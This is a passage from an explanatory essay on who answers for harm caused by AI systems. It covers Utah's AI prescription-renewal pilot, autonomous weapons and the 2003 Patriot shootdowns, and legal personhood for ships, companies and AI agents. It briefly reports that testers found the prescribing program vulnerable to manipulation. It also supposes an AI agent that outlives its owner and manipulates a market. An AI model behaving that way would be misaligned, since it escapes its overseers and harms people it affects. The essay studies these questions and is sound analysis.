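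Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the program, and Becker's describes this insurance as holding it to the same standard of accountability as a physician. But the policy can't do that by itself, because it covers only what Doctronic legally owes. State officials read Doctronic's terms of service and found a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient renewing three medicines every month would pay $72 in six months, so the cap would be $200. If a court had upheld those terms, the insurer would have had almost nothing to pay.

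In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement for which doctors can be sued. *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, lists updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, criticised the agreement in *JAMA Health Forum*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the program's errors injure patients. The agreement expressly preserves every legal remedy, but that doesn't establish what the remedies are. A court would have to decide whether to judge the program like a doctor, by the standard of care, or like a product,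 by whether it was defective. It would also have to divide responsibility among the company, the reviewing doctor, the named prescriber and the pharmacist. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says that courts haven't worked this out, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She is now on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers.

### What the first five months showed

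Utah released results after five months, while doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the rest they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the others too cautious.

| Out of 100 requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
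|---|---|---|
| **Program recommended renewal** | 66 | 6 (wanted more information first) |
| **Program passed the case to a doctor** | 19 | 9 (thought this unnecessary) |

The six in the top row matter most because, without advance review, about one request in 16 would have led to a renewal that a doctor wanted to check further. Wanting to check a renewal doesn't mean it was dangerous. According to the state's slides, the disagreements generally involved mild risk, and doctors agreed with the program as often as they agreed with one another.

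Agreement shows that the program behaves much like the doctors who review it, but it is weaker evidence of safety, partly because the doctors judged each renewal from information the program had gathered. If the program failed to ask about a new symptom, both could make the same mistake. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem because its graders worked from separate and better images. In a comparable test of Doctronic, a doctor would interview the patient and consult the full medical record without seeing the program's answer, and the study would then track what happened to the patient.

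Reviewers may also agree with an AI when they would have reached a different answer on their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Nobody has shown that Utah's reviewers behave this way, but a 91% agreement rate can't rule it out.

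Serious harm may also be too rare to show up in the first two phases. If 1,250 patients pass through them without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/1,250, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 renewals. Ordinary renewals cause harm too, and nobody seems to have a good figure for how often.

*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found that the program might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

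### The medical board objects

Utah's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect, and that a patient who keeps renewing without such a decision can spend years on the wrong treatment.

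The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It reminded the board's members that their role was advisory and complained that they had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the message had been "you don't have a say in it".

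The state's reply was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about the later phases, when that review would shrink. The board also described how doctors should handle refills, which is not always how they do. The state pointed out in its memorandum that a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills without reaching the prescriber. But it conceded that incomplete records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It recommended encouraging patients to share their full records, but not requiring them to.

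Other medical groups sided with the board. The American College of Physicians urged it to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". The federal government has mostly not intervened, and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to.

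### The pilot at the end of 2026

Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months from its signing and could be extended once, by up to a year. In July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, doctors were still reviewing every order, although the company expected to move to full automation soon. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from its list.

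Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots that Utah announced in October. One company will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions and another will plan pelvic floor exercises. The third, Nolla Health, prescribes eight acne creams and gels, and is allowed to start treatments as well as continue them. Its prescriptions still carry a clinician's name, though no clinician writes them. Mello had warned that approval of one narrow use tends to lead to much wider ones, and in Utah it did so within a year.

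The state changed how it treats the medical board. Nolla met with the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctronic's agreement has no such requirement.

Utah is considering whether to license medical AI somewhat as it licenses doctors. Its slides outline a scheme in which the FDA evaluates a system's training, the state supervises it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division can act against it afterwards. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI system count as a prescriber if its state authorised it and the FDA cleared it. A licence would at least give somebody the power to demand explanations and stop the system, as California's DMV can with robotaxis. But unlike a doctor, an AI system can change overnight if the company replaces its model, so regulators would have to decide which updates require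 a new examination.

### Mock jurors and the doctor who disagrees

Even when a doctor makes the final decision, fear of a lawsuit may push them towards the AI's answer. Researchers have tested part of this idea by asking members of the public to judge hypothetical malpractice cases.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Lawyers had generally assumed that standard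 care was the safe choice whatever the software recommended.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

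| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who missed a problem looked considerably worse if an AI had found it, but only slightly better if the AI had missed it too, by a margin that could be chance. A radiologist who thinks a scan is clear therefore has a strong reason to report an abnormality anyway if the AI has flagged it. If the flag is false, the patient has an unnecessary scan or biopsy, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. Kentucky's judges faced a similar imbalance when they set bail.

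Information about the AI's errors reduced the effect in at least one of the two cases. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the brain-bleed patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. In the cancer case, the drop was small and could have been due to chance. If courts let jurors hear such figures, doctors might face less legal risk when they disagree with the AI.

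Both studies used short written cases, without opposing experts or jury deliberation, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. Neither tested a doctor sued for acting on an AI's false alarm. But most malpractice claims end without a trial, and both the lawyers who settle them and the doctors who fear them rely partly on guesses about what jurors would think. A hospital could reduce the pressure to agree with the AI by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's, but a patient's lawyer could then find a written record of every disagreement.

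## Weapons that select targets: a transfer that governments say they refuse

Utah lets a program renew prescriptions under the name of a doctor who made no decision. Most governments say they would never accept a similar arrangement in war. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

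The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. A person still switches the weapon on and may tell it what to look for. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that this person may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Authority over a particular attack can therefore move to the machine even if people keep every other decision.

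### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that using such weapons would be unethical because nobody could fairly answer for what they did. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It doesn't malfunction. It understands the situation and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked who should face trial instead, and reasoned roughly as follows:

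1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine whom it attacked.
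4. The machine cannot be responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer, and suffer in a way that people would find morally compelling.
5. An army that uses such a weapon therefore breaks the first condition.

Steps 2 and 3 apply Matthias's responsibility gap to the battlefield. The first step makes that gap a reason to reject the weapon, and Sparrow gives two arguments for it. One is that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The other is that the laws of war lose much of their force if prosecutors can't identify anyone responsible for war crimes. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and thinks anti-personnel mines share this fault.

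He compares the machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions but can't fully understand their moral weight. A commander doesn't control a child the way a gunner controls a gun, yet it would be wrong to punish the child as an adult. A child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height, so unreliability isn't the main problem.

The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow meant machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, and he thought existing "fire and forget" weapons raised no new ethical question. The UN draft is much broader and would cover a missile with a fixed program that attacks anything matching a certain radar signal. Sparrow would probably treat the missile's user like an officer who orders artillery fire.

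### Replies to Sparrow

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not apply when a machine takes the subordinate's place, because the subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine without criminal intent has not committed one.

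It makes more sense to judge the commander's own decision to use the weapon. A post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog argues that there is no responsibility gap if people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes. The gap is most plausible when they don't know. Even then, a court can ask whether they should have known, for instance because nobody had tested the weapon near civilians. The remaining case is a commander who took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky. Careful artillery gunners are sometimes unlucky too, and few people think that makes artillery immoral. This answer seems good for weapons with fixed programs, but weaker for the machines Sparrow imagined, whose choices would no longer reflect the commander's.

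In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. According to Sparrow, armed forces already preferred to say that the officer who sends a weapon into battle accepts the risk. He objected that this could mean punishing officers for things they could not control. A volunteer who knew the terms would have less reason to complain. But while a company can agree to pay for harm it didn't cause, it is much less clear that a person can agree to be guilty of it. Imprisoning a blameless volunteer also might not satisfy the victims' families.

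A more fundamental reply is that preventing wrongful deaths matters more than having someone to hold responsible. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because it doesn't panic or seek revenge. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill 20 people in a campaign, with someone held responsible for each death, while machines would wrongly kill five, with nobody held responsible. Sparrow's first step favours the human crews, which would be very hard to justify to the 15 people who would have lived if machines had been used.

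Some governments already give this reply. In a machine-made transcript of talks in September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Russia's delegate says that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to limit. No public data establish whether they do. Limiting harm and holding armies accountable are also connected, because an army that never has to answer for wrongful deaths has less reason to keep them rare.

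### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake.

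The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the aircraft's descent matched the flight profile by which Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery sent the electronic signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The soldiers saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

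If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for being based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have.

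Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, Patriot units near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. One battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as its launcher was ready. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the Patriot missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

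The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different version, taken from the military's own summary, in which the command centre ordered the launch. It adds that two batteries and the centre all reported the same missile, and that each report made the others more confident. The two versions differ on whether anybody had decided to shoot, but they can be reconciled if the official summary treated the "ready" order as an order to fire.

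Patriot performed well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and concluded that Patriot had stopped eight and probably the ninth. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and American batteries mistakenly shot down two of the aircraft. Those two shootdowns were 18% of the batteries' engagements, because they engaged only 11 targets. As with Horizon's false shortfalls, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of detections false when real cases are rare.

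### What the reviews said about supervision and blame

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that the crews' training had not covered this. The army's board of inquiry concluded that the crews' training was too limited for such a lethal system.

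Hawley traces the errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier, and warns against blaming the operators too much. In 1992 he had written a paper cautioning the army about automatic mode. A specialist on the later inquiry told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

The military punished nobody for shooting down the Tornado. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found that the missile crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Hawley says an army board recommended a reprimand in the F/A-18 case for the officer who gave the "ready" order, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight. A military spokeswoman later told The Washington Post that no disciplinary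 action was warranted.

The crews therefore did not become moral crumple zones. That was probably fair, but the inquiries also led to no public penalties for the people who set the classification criteria or shortened the training. The families got an explanation, although White's family waited more than 20 months for a summary that did not explain why operators had mistaken a plane for a missile.

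### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that many philosophers think they are right to do so. As robots cause more harm, more victims will look for a culprit and find none, because the robot doesn't deserve punishment and the people behind it may not either. Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to close than a gap in liability, since an insurer can pay damages but can't provide someone who deserves punishment.

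Danaher warns that the public may punish a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. The killing of the air traffic controller after the Überlingen collision shows that the danger of scapegoating is real. Danaher also sees an opportunity for people who want criminal justice to rely less on retribution.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, a 2020 reply, questions whether the intuitions behind the wish to punish deserve any weight. Those intuitions may be unreliable, but governments would still have to deal with the angry families who hold them. But White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible and did not want them punished. He understood what they had been doing, and families may be less likely to have that understanding when a machine acts alone.

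In a later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) gives a reason to welcome some responsibility gaps. A tragic choice is one in which every option involves a serious moral loss. A commander might have to choose between bombing a rocket launcher beside an occupied house and letting it fire on a town. Danaher says people can cope with such a choice by persuading themselves that it wasn't tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the psychological consequences. Handing it to another person only moves the psychological burden, but a machine doesn't feel that burden, so delegating to one may reduce the burden overall. Society gets that benefit only if it accepts that sometimes nobody will be responsible.

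The relief is real, since commanders who have to make such choices can suffer for decades, but it does nothing for the people in the house. Commanders spared this suffering might also order more strikes of this kind. And the argument applies only to choices where every option is bad. The Patriot crews faced no such dilemma, because holding fire would have been right in both cases, but they had the wrong information.

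### What governments have agreed

The main American rule is a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, the kind of job Patriot was doing in 2003, are exempt from this review.

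Hawley is sceptical of such language. He writes that air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. In practice, it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed ways to achieve this, including limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ensuring that someone could switch the weapon off in time. In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), the international campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's sentence about machines and added that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control,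 which is a stricter demand than "appropriate" judgement.

The experts adopted a non-binding report by consensus in early September, affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, and the final version dropped references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last two matter most for answerability, because an army can't properly explain an attack if it can't reconstruct why the weapon chose its target.

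Governments also disagree about what they have accepted. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that "control and human judgment" should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Governments can therefore all affirm human control while allowing very different weapons.

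On 21 November, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

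China and the United States have made a clearer promise about nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The promise has no means of verification, and it was probably easy to make, since neither leader had much reason to hand that decision to an AI system.

It is less clear what Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying both leaders had accepted that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) noted that no written statement from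 the talks included this. If both governments confirmed Bessent's version, it would be a major commitment, but "take part" could still mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button.

### Approval in seconds

A person who approves a machine's proposal in a few seconds has the formal authority to refuse it. Whether they really decide depends on what they know and what they can do with the time. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute, longer than TCAS typically gives a pilot. But almost everything they knew about the target came from the system that proposed shooting it, which they had learned to trust, so they had hardly any basis for refusing.

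More time would have helped in that case, because the aircraft's path was about to change, but operators won't always have it. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific approval before firing. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and he accepts that a mass attack would require near-autonomous operation. Sparrow expected the same pressure to spread. Faster weapons leave less time for approval, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its supervisor, so any country that removes the supervisor gains an advantage.

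The number of refusals doesn't show whether human approval is an effective check. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches half of the errors and approves everything else, for a total of 25 refusals. A hurried reviewer refuses 2% of proposals roughly at random, for a total of 20. The totals are similar, but the careful reviewer prevents 25 wrongful attacks and the hurried reviewer prevents about one. An army could tell them apart by planting known false targets in exercises. Patriot crews now train on incidents like those of 2003, though Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

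If the final approval adds little, people make the real decisions earlier, when they choose the software's criteria, search area and operating mode. The chair of the UN talks raised this possibility when he asked whether humans could exercise control before a weapon selects its target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Such control could work well for a weapon that searches for submarines in a closed stretch of sea for an hour, but it would work poorly in a city, where the people near a target change from minute to minute. In either case, the people who made the earlier choices would have to answer for them, which requires a record of who they were and what they knew.

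The UN's definition could make quick approvals more attractive. The chair explained in September that the definition depends on what a system can do, so a weapon with an automatic mode should count even when its crew use another mode. But a system that cannot fire until somebody clicks would seem to fall outside the definition, however little thought goes into the click. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), from a series of intergovernmental meetings on military AI, does address software that advises on such decisions. It calls for the software to support human judgement without replacing it, and for human involvement to take account of training and fatigue, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

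## Ships, companies and AI systems as parties that answer for harm

Until 1846, English juries could blame a ladder or a locomotive for a death, and courts still arrest ships. A company has no body or mind, but it can owe damages and commit crimes. Legislators could in principle make an AI system answer for harm too, although many governments insist that responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a weapon. Whether making an AI system answerable would help the people it harmed depends on who would end up paying and whether the penalty would change anything.

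### Objects that killed people

For centuries, a coroner's jury in England could declare that an object or animal had caused a death. It then became a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", and its owner had to surrender it or pay its value. The proceeds went to the Crown, or to a local lord or institution with the right to them. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes how William le Cupere of Bedford climbed a ladder into a church belfry in 1272 to look for pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury named the ladder, which it valued at sixpence, although he had climbed off it before he fell. Kirton-Darling suspects that the jurors were informally punishing the local prior over safety.

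The owner bore the loss, whatever the jury said about the object. Nobody had to prove that the owner had been careless, although juries often considered carelessness when they set the value. The dead person's family had no right to the money but sometimes received it. In 1825, for example, the widow of a London hairdresser got the £50 deodand on the coach and horses that had run him over.

Deodands became much larger when fatal railway accidents began. On Christmas Eve 1841, a train hit a landslide at Sonning, and its heavy goods wagons crushed the third-class carriages, which the company had placed near the engine. Nine people died according to Kirton-Darling, or eight according to other accounts. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and imposed a deodand of £1,000.

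Senior judges often struck down deodands on technicalities. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of parliament, told the Commons about a £2,000 deodand against a railway company that had kept on an employee it knew to be guilty of gross offences. The judges struck it down even though Wakley had checked the paperwork with the Attorney General beforehand.

In 1846 Lord Campbell introduced one bill to abolish deodands and another to let bereaved families sue. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he pointed out that a man could claim damages if a railway company's negligence broke his leg, but that there was "no remedy whatever" if it killed him. He had also heard that one railway company could muster 80 votes against the bills. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, called the deodand barbarous and absurd. But, according to Hansard, he also warned that deodands were "the only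 security now" against reckless killing, so Parliament should not abolish them without passing the other bill.

Both bills passed. Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)* reproduces the first, which ended deodands from 1 September 1846. The second, UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, made the wrongdoer "answerable in Damages" to the family, but only if the family could prove that someone was at fault, which a deodand had never required. Many families of dead factory workers and miners later lost their claims because they could not prove fault.

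### Ships under arrest

A ship can do serious damage, and its owner may be a shell company overseas. Maritime law therefore lets the injured party sue the ship itself. Officials arrest it in port, and if nobody appears to defend the case and pay the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to raise the money. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court allowed such a claim against a steamship that had sunk a brig, even though New York law had forced the ship to take on the pilot who was at fault.

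*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats the ship as a model for AI systems whose owners nobody can find. It describes maritime law as turning the vessel into a person that courts can always punish. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues instead that suing an object is only a way to reach absent or unknown owners, and that it no more makes the ship responsible than *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) made the wine responsible. The second reading seems better, because the owner is the one who loses the ship.

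Holding a ship itself liable works because ships are valuable and hard to copy, and they eventually have to enter a port. It fails if the ship has sunk. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, its owner asked American courts to limit its liability to the value of the surviving lifeboats and its earnings from the voyage, about $92,000 in total.

### Companies as defendants

A company can be made to pay for harm, as a ship's owner can, and it can also be convicted of a crime. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court considered a railroad whose managers had illegally refunded part of the freight charge on sugar. The trial court had fined the company $108,000 and an assistant traffic manager $6,000. The company objected that its fine punished shareholders who had done nothing wrong. The justices replied that corporations handled most interstate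 business, and that exempting them from punishment would take away the only effective means of controlling that business. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the decision for rejecting the old doctrine that corporations could not commit crimes.

Three features make companies useful defendants, and none of them requires a company to feel guilt. Companies have assets, so a victim can collect damages. They have officers whom a court can question and, if they are personally guilty, punish. A Swiss court punished Skyguide's managers after the Überlingen collision. Companies can also change what they do, for example by replacing a manager or redesigning a product.

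Holding a company responsible for harm fails when the company is too poor to pay. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had severely injured a pedestrian. William Carlton had divided his taxi fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay personally on the facts alleged, and said that if the minimum was too low, legislators should raise it.

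Limited assets also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, which the legal economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, and could prevent it by spending $200,000 a year. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the company has only $10 million, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, so it saves money by not taking the precaution. Compulsory insurance can correct this if the cover is large enough and the insurer charges careless companies more.

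### Can a group deserve blame?

The justices in 1909 gave a practical reason for punishing companies. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011) and argue that an organised group can be responsible in its own right. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they could bear the loss of pay.

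| | Danger is serious | Device would work | Cost is bearable | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third worker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for buying the device, but every member votes against buying it. A group that votes this way can't explain its decision, because the reasons it accepts support the opposite one. To be consistent, it may have to decide by the votes on the reasons and buy a device that every member voted against. List and Pettit conclude that the group's judgements are not simply the sum of its members' judgements.

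They hold that any agent, human or not, is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions. It must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge which is better, and have enough control to choose between them. They think a well-organised company can meet all three. If companies could not be held responsible, they argue, people could organise themselves so that nobody was at fault for a serious harm. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not convict anyone of a crime that matched the scale of the disaster.

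One objection is that the people who design the voting procedure should answer for what it produces. List and Pettit can accept this, since they want to hold the group responsible in addition to its members. Their argument is persuasive as a reason to hold a company responsible even when each employee was only slightly at fault. It is less persuasive as a reason to think a company can deserve to suffer, because shareholders, staff and customers bear the cost of any fine.

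List applied the same conditions to AI in a 2021 paper and tentatively concluded that an AI system could meet them. He suggested that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to make moral judgements or if some arrangement transfers the liability to somebody else. Current AI systems can compare options and give moral reasons for choosing one, so they may partly meet the second of the conditions List applied. Researchers disagree about how reliably those reasons guide the systems' behaviour.

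But philosophers' tests for responsibility leave out most of what a victim needs from a defendant. Even an AI system that met all three conditions might be useless as a defendant to the people it harmed. A ship is a very good defendant, although it meets none of the conditions.

| | Ship | Company | AI system today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a victim can collect** | The vessel and its cargo | Assets and insurance | Nothing of its own |
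| **Who can explain the harm** | The crew, and the owner if found | Officers and staff | The developer and deployer, if found |
| **Whether a penalty can change its conduct** | Only through the owner and crew | Yes | Only if somebody retrains or restricts it, or if it has something to lose |
| **How easily it can start again** | With difficulty | By closing and reopening under another name | By copying itself, at very little cost |

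### The European "electronic person"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018, partly because they thought the idea was based on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in October 2020 Parliament said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

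Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, dismisses the European Parliament's 2017 proposal to make robots "electronic persons" as a publicity stunt, alongside Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia. That is a little harsh, because Parliament listed the new status next to compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which could have given an electronic person money to pay for harm. But if an insurer or a fund will pay, it isn't clear what the robot's legal status adds. Britain's rules for self-driving cars, for example, make an insurer pay without making the car a legal person.

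### The case for limited personhood

Leibo and colleagues begin with an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it causes a serious loss, perhaps by manipulating a market, and its victims have nobody to sue. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. On this view, a legislature could let courts punish such an agent without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

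Leibo and colleagues propose that AI agents register and hold capital or insurance against the harm they may cause. A court could then seize an agent's money or cancel its registration, and the companies that run the underlying models would refuse to serve it. The alternative is to require a human or corporate sponsor for every agent, but Leibo and colleagues think this will often fail because sponsors can die, hide behind anonymous companies or argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did.

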